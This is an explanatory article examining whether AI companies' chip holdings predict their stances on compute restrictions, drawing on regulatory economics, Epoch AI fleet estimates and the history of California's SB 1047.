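# Which AI companies have supported or opposed compute restrictions, and whether their chip holdings predict it

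## Compute restrictions and the claim that large holders favour them

Compute restrictions are government rules that limit who may buy, use or rent the chips behind modern artificial intelligence (AI), or that put duties on developers whose models take more than a set amount of computing power to train. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and since 2024 state and federal politicians have fought over duties on the largest training runs. AI companies have argued on both sides. One popular explanation is that firms with plenty of computing power back restrictions because the rules hurt competitors who have less. Economists developed versions of this idea long ago for oil refiners, truckers and bootleggers, and since 2023 investors, officials and journalists have applied it to specific AI companies.

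### Chips, owners and tenants

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications at once. Training a model consists mostly of repeatedly multiplying big tables of numbers while adjusting the model's internal values (its parameters, or weights) until its predictions improve. A large training run connects tens of thousands of chips with fast memory and networking. The industry calls this computing power "compute." A trained model also uses compute for every answer it gives a user.

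Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold on the open market, and AMD is its main American rival. Neither runs its own factories, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes chips for both. Google and Amazon also design chips, chiefly for their own data centres. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that own very large data centres and rent out computing by the hour or on contracts lasting years. Meta owns chips on a similar scale but uses most of them itself. OpenAI and Anthropic, which train some of the strongest models, have rented most of the compute they use. A company's "holdings" can therefore mean chips it owns or chips it has secured by long contract. These should be counted separately, because a change in chip prices can help companies that own chips while hurting those that rent them.

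Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. They measure a training run by its total arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and 10^26 FLOP is a common legal threshold for a very large run. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the lower rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 30,000 H100s running for a little over three months. At $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $140 million. A FLOP threshold is therefore also a rough spending threshold, which falls as chips get cheaper.

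### What the restrictions do and who pays for them

Export controls work through licences. A company that wants to ship chips abroad first checks them against the Commerce Control List, a government catalogue with separate entries for chips above certain performance levels. Whether the company needs a licence depends on the entry, the destination, the buyer and the buyer's intended use. If it needs one, it applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the system. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, any of which may object. Under published rules, officials favour approval, favour refusal (a "presumption of denial") or decide case by case. A licence may carry conditions, such as a cap on quantity. American rules also cover chips made in Taiwanese factories because they are made with American technology.

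Much of the dispute over chip exports is about chip performance levels and how regulators lean when they review licence applications. Moving a country from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review may open a closed market without a new act of Congress.

Duties on developers do not limit chip purchases. Instead, a developer whose training run exceeds a set threshold must test the model, report on it or submit to an audit. California's SB 1047 (2024) is the best-known early attempt. According to *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), the bill would have covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model and used a specified, high level of computing power. Anthropic proposed a federal version in June 2026, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP combined with either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending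 (Quartz, 2026).

The company with the legal duty isn't always the one that ends up paying. Economists use "incidence" to mean who ultimately bears a cost, and it is a better basis for sorting the restrictions than their legal form.

| Where the cost falls | What the rule does | Who could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers of chips | Closes a market, or makes the seller offer its stock to favoured buyers first | Buyers in the markets that stay open, who face less competition for the same chips |
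| Foreign buyers | Denies or delays licences, or caps quantities | Developers elsewhere who compete with them; anyone who already owns chips in the restricted country |
| Domestic developers above a training threshold | Requires tests, audits, reports or a wait | Developers below the threshold; very large developers whose rivals sit just above it |

An export control usually falls under both of the first two rows. How the cost is split between them depends on demand elsewhere. If Nvidia can sell every blocked chip to someone else at the same price, it loses little and the foreign buyer bears nearly all of the cost. If it can't, Nvidia loses the sale.

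### Regulation that industries ask for

The usual starting point in the economics literature is Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and benefit from it. His first example was the American quota on oil imports, which raised the cost of petroleum products by $5 billion or more a year. Stigler argued that refiners preferred the quota to a cash subsidy because they would have to share the cash with every new firm it attracted, whereas limits on output or entry keep the benefit with existing firms. He proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry, and noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

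According to the same article, small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, which complicates the expectation that the biggest firms will get their way. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners received an import quota equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%. Exemptions for small developers in AI bills may partly result from the same influence.

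People now call Stigler's idea "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in that article. A retrospective in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in the piece, starting with overclaiming, and cites the sentence about industries acquiring regulation as an example. The economist Sam Peltzman holds a milder view that fits AI better. As Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes it, a rule can do good on balance and still favour large firms. Established companies can bear the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit. On this view, showing that an AI safety rule favours incumbents does not settle whether the rule is good.

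Stigler's refiners wanted a rule that made them money directly. It is less obvious why a firm would want one that raises its own costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed when it pays. Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors, each of which produces until its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) equals the market price. Now something raises costs: a contest over a scarce input, say, or a new regulation. The small firms cut output, the price rises, and the dominant firm sells at the higher price. If the dominant firm keeps its own output fixed, the model implies a price rise of

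Δp = ΔMC × s / (s + d)

where ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost, s is the extra output they supply when the price goes up by one unit, and d is the amount by which buyers cut back for the same increase. The dominant firm profits if Δp is larger than the rise in its own average cost. When buyers barely react to price, d is close to zero and almost all of the rivals' extra cost passes into the price. When buyers leave at the smallest increase, nothing passes through and the strategy fails.

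So a company can't answer the charge merely by pointing to its own compliance costs, because the charge depends on how they compare with its rivals'. Salop and Scheffman give the extreme case of a mandatory product standard that shuts rivals out and costs the dominant firm almost nothing. A firm can also raise its rivals' costs without legislation. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) analyses "overbuying", in which a firm does this by buying up an input, and scarce AI chips are an obvious candidate.

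In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle recalled reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s and being surprised that industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He explained this with the example of a coalition behind laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drink, and they supply the public reason for them. Bootleggers support the same laws because they then have Sunday's customers to themselves.

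The Baptists in this account can be sincere, and a single AI company can be both the Baptist, who supports a restriction on principle, and the bootlegger, who profits from it. The firms that train the largest models hold a lot of compute and are also the first to see what those models can do. Their support for a restriction is about equally consistent with sincere alarm and self-interest, so a correlation between holdings and positions, if there is one, would not show their motives.

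### Who has made the charge

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm a16z invests in AI start-ups, brought Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists into the AI debate in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that he compared calls for AI regulation to the campaign for Prohibition, which had both true believers and criminals who expected to get rich. In a manifesto that June, quoted by Fudzilla (2023), he warned of "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source software. Later that year, according to Business Insider, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, similarly accused some large technology companies of spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source.

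Critics of SB 1047 made the same argument, telling Goldman that the bill could concentrate AI in the hands of a few rich companies. But much of Big Tech also criticized the bill, and Anthropic had stepped back from supporting it.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, has been the most persistent accuser. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, defended Anthropic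 as "one of the good guys". Hoffman said that Greylock has invested in Anthropic, which Fortune (2025) also noted.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his fullest reply in August 2026, after Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker had repeated the charge on a podcast. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) reported Amodei as saying that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has backed exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget. Lawfare found that he also emphasised sparing small companies elsewhere in his writing. Kahn thought that large firms probably do find compliance easier, but that this proves less than Sacks thinks, since San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants even though restaurants face plenty of regulation.

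In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that calling for regulation gets Anthropic accused of regulatory capture, and then calls for more regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which drew the same accusation, proposes duties on frontier developers, including Anthropic, and continues to support chip export controls, whose costs fall on different firms. Sacks replied that the duties were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen (2026), who reported the exchange in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, contrasted this with a point that safety advocates have long made, that small models carry risks too, especially ones that anyone can download and modify.

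Some writers who don't oppose regulation are also suspicious of Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's worry is genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow, and asked who should set the pace. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supported regulation but wanted it to come from someone other than Anthropic and OpenAI.

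These charges all concern size, money or a lead over competitors, and chips hardly come up. Linking them to compute takes a further step, which Amodei partly concedes. He told his critics that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models take so much compute to train and run. Chip holdings are a stand-in for size that outsiders can estimate. But a restriction can also change the price of the chips themselves, which gives holders a second way to gain or lose.

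### Two invented examples

The numbers in both of these examples are made up, and round.

To illustrate Sacks's argument, suppose first that a law imposes a fixed compliance cost of $10 million on every large training run. That cost is 10% of the budget for a smaller developer whose run costs $100 million, but only 1% for a larger one whose run costs $1 billion.

However, if the law applies only above a threshold of $100 million, a developer spending $90 million pays nothing, and the firm just above the threshold bears the heaviest relative burden. Two laboratories that each spend $1 billion gain no advantage over each other. A large developer gains an advantage only over rivals that spend less than it does but more than the threshold, so whether the law can be used against competitors depends on whether any such rivals exist. Amodei's defence works well for true start-ups but less well for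 mid-sized challengers.

A fixed cost also differs from the costs in the formula above because it doesn't raise the cost of producing one more unit, so it gives small firms no reason to cut output. It harms them by pushing some out of the market or discouraging others from entering. Salop and Scheffman briefly allow for this. In *Raising rivals fixed costs*, Hviid and Olczak observe that the traditional literature had concentrated on variable costs, and they examine fixed costs.

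Suppose, as a second example, that a shortage raises the price of renting a chip by 25%, from $2 to $2.50 an hour. An owner who rents out one million chips for all 8,760 hours of the year then earns 1,000,000 × 8,760 × $0.50, or about $4.4 billion, more. Tenants on short contracts pay that sum. A tenant with a long fixed-price contract pays nothing extra until it expires, and until then is in much the same position as an owner. An owner who uses the chips itself receives no extra cash, but its competitors who rent now have higher costs. Owners who are still expanding also lose something, because new chips cost more too.

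Export controls that keep chips out of China do not make them scarce in the United States, and may lower rental prices there if the chips are sold to American buyers instead. If the rental price fell by 25%, the owner in the example would lose $4.4 billion a year and its tenants would save the same amount. The real effect could be much smaller, since a manufacturer that loses a market may order fewer chips. The controls make chips scarce in China, so a Chinese company with a large stock would see the value of its chips rise. An American owner might still favour the controls because they hold back Chinese competitors in the market for AI models, but that benefit is separate from the value of its chips, and its tenants share it.

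### The simple claim and the conditional one

People who say that big holders of compute favour restrictions may mean either of two things.

The simplest version of the claim is that the more compute a company has, the more it will support any restriction on compute. This is easy to test by comparing companies' estimated chip holdings with their recorded positions, but it treats very different rules as one. A hyperscaler with data centres abroad might lose a lot from an export cap and little from an annual audit. If it opposed the cap and accepted the audit, the test would count one failure and one success without explaining the difference.

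The conditional version of the claim is that large holders support restrictions whose cost falls on their rivals. This is much closer to what the economists argued, since Salop and Scheffman's condition compares firms' costs and does not depend on their size. But it is too flexible. If a company with a very large fleet of chips opposes a bill, a defender of the claim can reply that the cost must have fallen on that company, and if it supports the bill, that the cost must have fallen on its rivals. This infers who bears the cost from the company's position and then uses that to explain the position, so no behaviour could count against the theory. Stigler came close to this circular reasoning when he wrote that rules which plainly hurt an industry are exceptions that "can be explained by the same theory".

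Stigler's own article also shows how to avoid this problem. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railroads. Stigler tried to explain why some states were stricter than others using three facts about each state in 1930: how many trucks its farmers had, how far the average rail shipment travelled, and what share of its roads had a good surface. Trucks competed with trains mainly on short trips, so railroads had less to fear where rail hauls were long. Limits should have been looser in those states, and they were. Together the three measures accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. None of the measures came from what railroads or farmers had said about truck weights, so the data could have proved Stigler wrong.

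Testing the conditional claim on AI companies takes the same discipline. Before looking at any company's letter or lobbying record, one reads the rule and identifies who sells into the market it closes, who rents chips, who is above the threshold, and which of their competitors are too. Each company then gets a prediction: gain, loss or unclear. "Unclear" must be allowed because a firm that owns chips, rents them out overseas and has a stake in a model developer has conflicting interests. But if the prediction is "unclear" for most companies, the claim has little predictive value, even if it is right about the rest.

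## How much compute each company owns or rents

Few AI companies publish a count of their chips, so outsiders have to estimate them. The most complete attempt is *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from chipmakers' sales, company filings, analysts' reports and studies of large data centres. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned hardly any.

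### How outsiders estimate a fleet

Outsiders can estimate a company's chip holdings from the seller's revenue. Dividing Nvidia's revenue from each type of chip by the average price gives the number it sold. Nvidia has also said repeatedly that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts have estimated each customer's share. From these figures, Epoch AI put Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue at 21%, Meta's at 11% in 2024 and about 13% in 2025, and Amazon's and Google's at 8 or 9% each. The inputs are uncertain. The research firm Omdia, for example, estimated that Meta bought 224,000 of Nvidia's leading chips in 2024, though Meta had planned to buy 340,000.

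Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion doesn't account for memory or software, and Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training.

A tenant leaves no chip purchases to trace, so the usual route is through electricity. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Anthropic has disclosed nothing similar. Its figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rests mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI put its rival's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The calculation assumes that about half of this power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at roughly 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and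 that the rest ran Nvidia and Google chips, at 977. The blend is 865, so

1,377 megawatts × 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt ≈ 1.19 million H100-equivalents

with a 90% range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. Money points to a lower number. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% of OpenAI's bill, and 42% of OpenAI's fleet would be only 730,000. Anthropic's cheaper chips and a late rush of new capacity could explain the gap.

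The stated error is about 15% either way for Google's whole fleet, 20% for Meta's and closer to 30% for OpenAI's. Anthropic's true figure could be 45% above the central estimate. Chips also take months to install. About 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the delay is three months, or 12 million if it is six.

### The owners

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's supply, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). About three-quarters of Google's capacity came from TPUs, the chips it designs itself. A year earlier, Google owned about 1.36 million H100-equivalents.

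But Google's finance chief has said that about half of its AI computing goes to Google Cloud, which rents compute to outside customers, including Anthropic, and sells access to Google's own models. Search and advertising use some of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that, after excluding these uses and chips not yet installed, Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models, had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI used about 1.7 million at the time. So Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI rented, but DeepMind may have had slightly less available than OpenAI.

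Meta also owned more compute than its frontier laboratory used. It had about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 830,000 a year earlier, but the laboratory probably used less than half of them. Meta used many of the others to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. It had no cloud business, and in late 2025 it also began renting compute, with contracts that included $14.2 billion for CoreWeave, a company that specialises in renting out AI chips.

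The totals for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are rough estimates. Microsoft's share of Nvidia's sales was nearly twice Meta's in 2024 and about 1.6 times Meta's in 2025. Scaling up Meta's Nvidia chips by those ratios, and adding some from AMD, gives Microsoft about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and between 3 and 3.5 million a year later. Amazon seems to have bought about as many Nvidia chips as Google, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents. It had also deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, each worth about two-thirds of an H100, which brings its total to a little over 2 million. The same method gives Oracle about 1 million. These three totals add up to slightly less than the 6.9 million left after subtracting Google and Meta from the 71% share, so they are about right and perhaps a little low.

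Capital spending is harder to interpret, since companies don't say how much of it buys AI chips. In 2025 Microsoft spent about $110 billion, Google $90 billion and Meta $72 billion, according to Epoch AI. Amazon spent the most, but much of that went to warehouses. Spending by the large cloud companies had been growing about 70% a year, and Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that the companies expected similar growth that year.

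xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, was for a time the only major independent model developer that owned most of its chips. Its two Colossus sites near Memphis held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 170,000 a year earlier, and it rented a little more elsewhere. In May 2026 SpaceX became a landlord, letting all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. It then agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October. The company with more AI chips than any other in the world is therefore also somebody's tenant.

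### The tenants

OpenAI rents compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has since added Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's chip fleet grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.74 million in 2025. OpenAI's cloud bill was $16.3 billion in 2025, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

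Newer contracts are larger. OpenAI has leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That is five times the total capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025. OpenAI will also take 457 megawatts of AMD chips from the cloud company TensorWave over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). It may come to own some campuses itself. In November 2026 it made promises about electricity costs at future campuses that it "owns and operates" (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses*).

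Anthropic had about 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so its compute grew almost sixfold in a year. It depends less on Nvidia than OpenAI does. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and Amazon is its primary cloud provider.

Anthropic's contracts are public in unusual detail because it is preparing to sell shares. Its filing of 10 November 2026 listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, of which $70.7 billion is due in the year from the end of September (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). Earlier readings of the company's papers gave lower totals of $542 billion to $567 billion in October (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) and roughly $800 billion two days later (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).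 The terms for the three big clouds come from the amended filing of 2 November (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less; it can cancel only for a serious breach by Amazon |
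| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel for a breach, or drop blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | Either side can end the first agreements on 90 days' notice |

The Amazon contract covers up to 5 gigawatts, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), or more than three times Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025. The first SpaceX agreements cost $1.25 billion a month, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), but Anthropic could lose those chips in three months. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, and Forlini notes the filing's warning that they could put their own compute needs first.

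Anthropic has started a programme called Anthropic Direct to depend less on them, but it will lease the compute in the new data centres, and partners will secure the sites and the power. Global Data Center Hub (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin. It is unclear whether even Anthropic's own order for Google's chips is a purchase or a lease. In April 2026 Epoch AI expected Anthropic to buy about 600,000 TPUs outright that year, worth some 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI later described more than a gigawatt of TPU systems that Anthropic leases, with the hardware financed by about $35 billion of debt.

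If chip prices fall, Anthropic will still owe Google $121.3 billion, but it would get more computing for that money if the contract sets only the total and not a price per chip.

Companies that needed to rent more compute in 2026 faced rising prices. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of AI chips had risen about 30% so far that year, and thought demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. Google's contract with SpaceX costs $920 million a month for probably 280,000 H100-equivalents, or about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. That is at least three times what Epoch AI assumes Meta paid on its long contracts in late 2025, though Google's price may cover more than the chips.

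### Sellers, small developers and China

Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and kept very few. Its unsold inventory was worth $21 billion, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. It develops its own models, called Nemotron, at least partly on rented machines. Nvidia would rank near the bottom of a list of companies by holdings, although no company has more at stake in a rule about who may buy chips.

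Estimates for small developers of open-weight models are scarce. One of them, the American start-up Reflection AI, pays SpaceX $150 million a month. At the price Google pays, that is enough to rent about 46,000 H100-equivalents. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a leading open-weight model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s, so a developer of Reflection's size can afford a training run that is very large by 2024 standards.

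Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as their main source. Epoch AI doesn't break this total down by company. A laboratory with a tenth of it would have had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, half of what Anthropic rented a year earlier. Smuggling could change these figures a lot, since Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which count toward the totals of the companies that own them.

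### Companies in order of holdings

Companies took their positions on California's SB 1047 in 2024, when they all had much less compute. A graphic by the data-visualisation site Voronoi shows Google with 1.24 million H100-equivalents in mid-2024, Microsoft with 660,000, Meta with 400,000 and Amazon with 290,000. These figures come from an older Epoch AI series that compared chips by 16-bit speed, so only the companies' ranking can be safely compared with later figures.

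By late 2026, the end-of-2025 figures were also out of date, especially for companies that rent their compute. Some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 or 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which would roughly quadruple each company's H100-equivalents. SpaceX already had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by the middle of the year.

The table below gives each company's compute in millions of H100-equivalents. The same chip can appear twice, under its owner and under the company that rents it. Meta and Amazon are too close to rank with confidence, and so are Anthropic and Oracle.

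| Rank, end of 2025 | Company | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Used by its own AI laboratory, end of 2025 | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1.36 owned | 4.98 owned | 1.58 | Owner and landlord; designs chips; SpaceX's tenant from October 2026 |
| 2 | Microsoft | About 1.3 owned | 3 to 3.5 owned | Unknown | Owner and landlord; also rents some capacity |
| 3 | Meta | 0.83 owned | 2.31 owned | 1.00, including a little rented | Owner; tenant on contracts signed since 2025 |
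| 4 | Amazon | Over 0.4 owned | Just over 2 owned | Unknown | Owner and landlord; designs chips |
| 5 | OpenAI | 0.39 rented | 1.74 rented | 1.74 | Tenant |
| 6 | Anthropic | 0.21 rented | 1.19 rented | 1.19 | Tenant |
| 7 | Oracle | About 0.3 owned | About 1 owned | None of note | Owner and landlord |
| 8 | CoreWeave | 0.25 owned | 0.85 owned | None of note | Owner and landlord |
| 9 | xAI (SpaceX) | 0.17 owned, 0.03 rented | 0.55 owned, 0.06 rented | 0.64 | Owner; landlord since May 2026 |
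| 10 | Reflection AI | Unknown | Unknown; about 0.05 rented in 2026 | Unknown | Tenant |
| Unranked | Nvidia | Little beyond unsold stock | Little beyond unsold stock | Unknown | Seller |
| Unranked | All Chinese companies | Unknown | About 1 owned, without smuggled chips | Unknown | Owners; some also rent abroad |

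## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, when no American state had yet regulated the largest AI models. The bill would have covered few companies, but more than 150 companies, associations, investors and politicians opposed it, and opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists ten amended versions between March and August, so letters from the spring and from late August are about rather different bills.

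### What the bill required

The March 2024 version of SB 1047 defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or any other model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). The benchmark clause could have covered a small developer that found a way to build a strong model with less compute. Before training, the developer had to either certify under penalty of perjury that it could rule out hazardous capabilities or adopt a list of safeguards.

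By June, amendments had removed the benchmark clause and added a cost test. The bill now covered only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, at a cost above $100 million at average cloud prices. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), before training such a model, a developer would have to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, it would have to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as a chemical attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage to infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and it would have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30% for a repeat violation.

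The bill had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. Under the June text, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP became the developer of a new covered model and took over responsibility for it. Below that amount, the original developer remained responsible for the altered copy. The Assembly committee doubted that this could work. According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion, according to a leak. If those figures are right, a stranger could alter a model with one 65-millionth of its training data, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result.

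Amendments in August, many of them at Anthropic's request, removed a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division and reduced the state's power to act before harm occurred. They also specified that someone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an open model would not count as its developer, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. The bill kept yearly outside audits and linked a company's liability for a disaster to the quality of its safety protocol.

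The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024), Newsom criticised "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He also objected that the bill sorted models by cost and size and ignored what they did.

### Who would have paid

SB 1047 would perhaps have covered no developers at first. In June 2024 the Assembly committee estimated that the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP was roughly ten times the compute used to train any existing model. But the 16,000 H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3 405B would have reached it in about six months. By the end of 2024 Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each had more than ten times as much computing capacity as that cluster, and could expect to cross the threshold within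 a model generation or two.

At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP already cost more than $100 million, so the compute test would have determined coverage in most cases. The cost test would have exempted runs above the compute threshold only if the rental price fell below about $1.43 an hour. Hardly any smaller company was near the threshold in 2024, so the compliance costs would have fallen almost entirely on the largest developers.

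The bill would have burdened some of these companies more than others, though. Companies that rented out very large clusters would have had to identify any customer who bought enough compute to train a covered model, ask what it was for, keep records for seven years and be able to shut the work down. The bill defined such a cluster by a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. This duty would have applied to cloud providers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, but not to their customers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The June text would also have made cloud companies and developers of covered models publish uniform prices. Wiener defended this as a protection for start-ups, and it would have threatened the private discounts that large cloud customers negotiate.

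The bill posed a separate problem for Meta, which can't control what other people do with a model once it publishes the weights. The fine-tuning rule would have left Meta answerable for most of the altered copies, though the Assembly committee's amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controls.

Nvidia had no duties under the bill. Developers below the threshold had none either, but many of them built products on models from companies above it, so their interest was mixed. The prediction from these facts is that the bill would hurt Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI, and would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic less, because those two had no cloud customers and already had safety protocols. For Nvidia and the developers below the threshold, the prediction is unclear.

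### The companies' positions

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote about the bill on 21 August 2024, and they disagreed. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter to Wiener from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Kwon mainly argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security that federal agencies should handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and might drive engineers out of California. He did not object to the thresholds, the audits or the cost of compliance. He also listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed. By his description, they would support a federal safety institute, research resources and education, and none would impose a duty on developers.

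Wiener replied that OpenAI had not addressed specific provisions, and that leaving California would achieve nothing because the bill applied to any company doing business there. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks* reported his reply and a complaint from two former OpenAI employees that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had previously called for regulation.

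Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom in August, some weeks after sending a "support if amended" letter, and judged that the bill's new text stood halfway between the original and the version it had asked for. Dario Amodei, who signed the August letter, thought that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but added that Anthropic was not certain. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024) called this cautious support. Amodei thought companies like his could manage the burden and said that the bill would largely exempt smaller companies. He still had reservations about the audits, court orders before any harm had occurred, and the identity checks on cloud customers.

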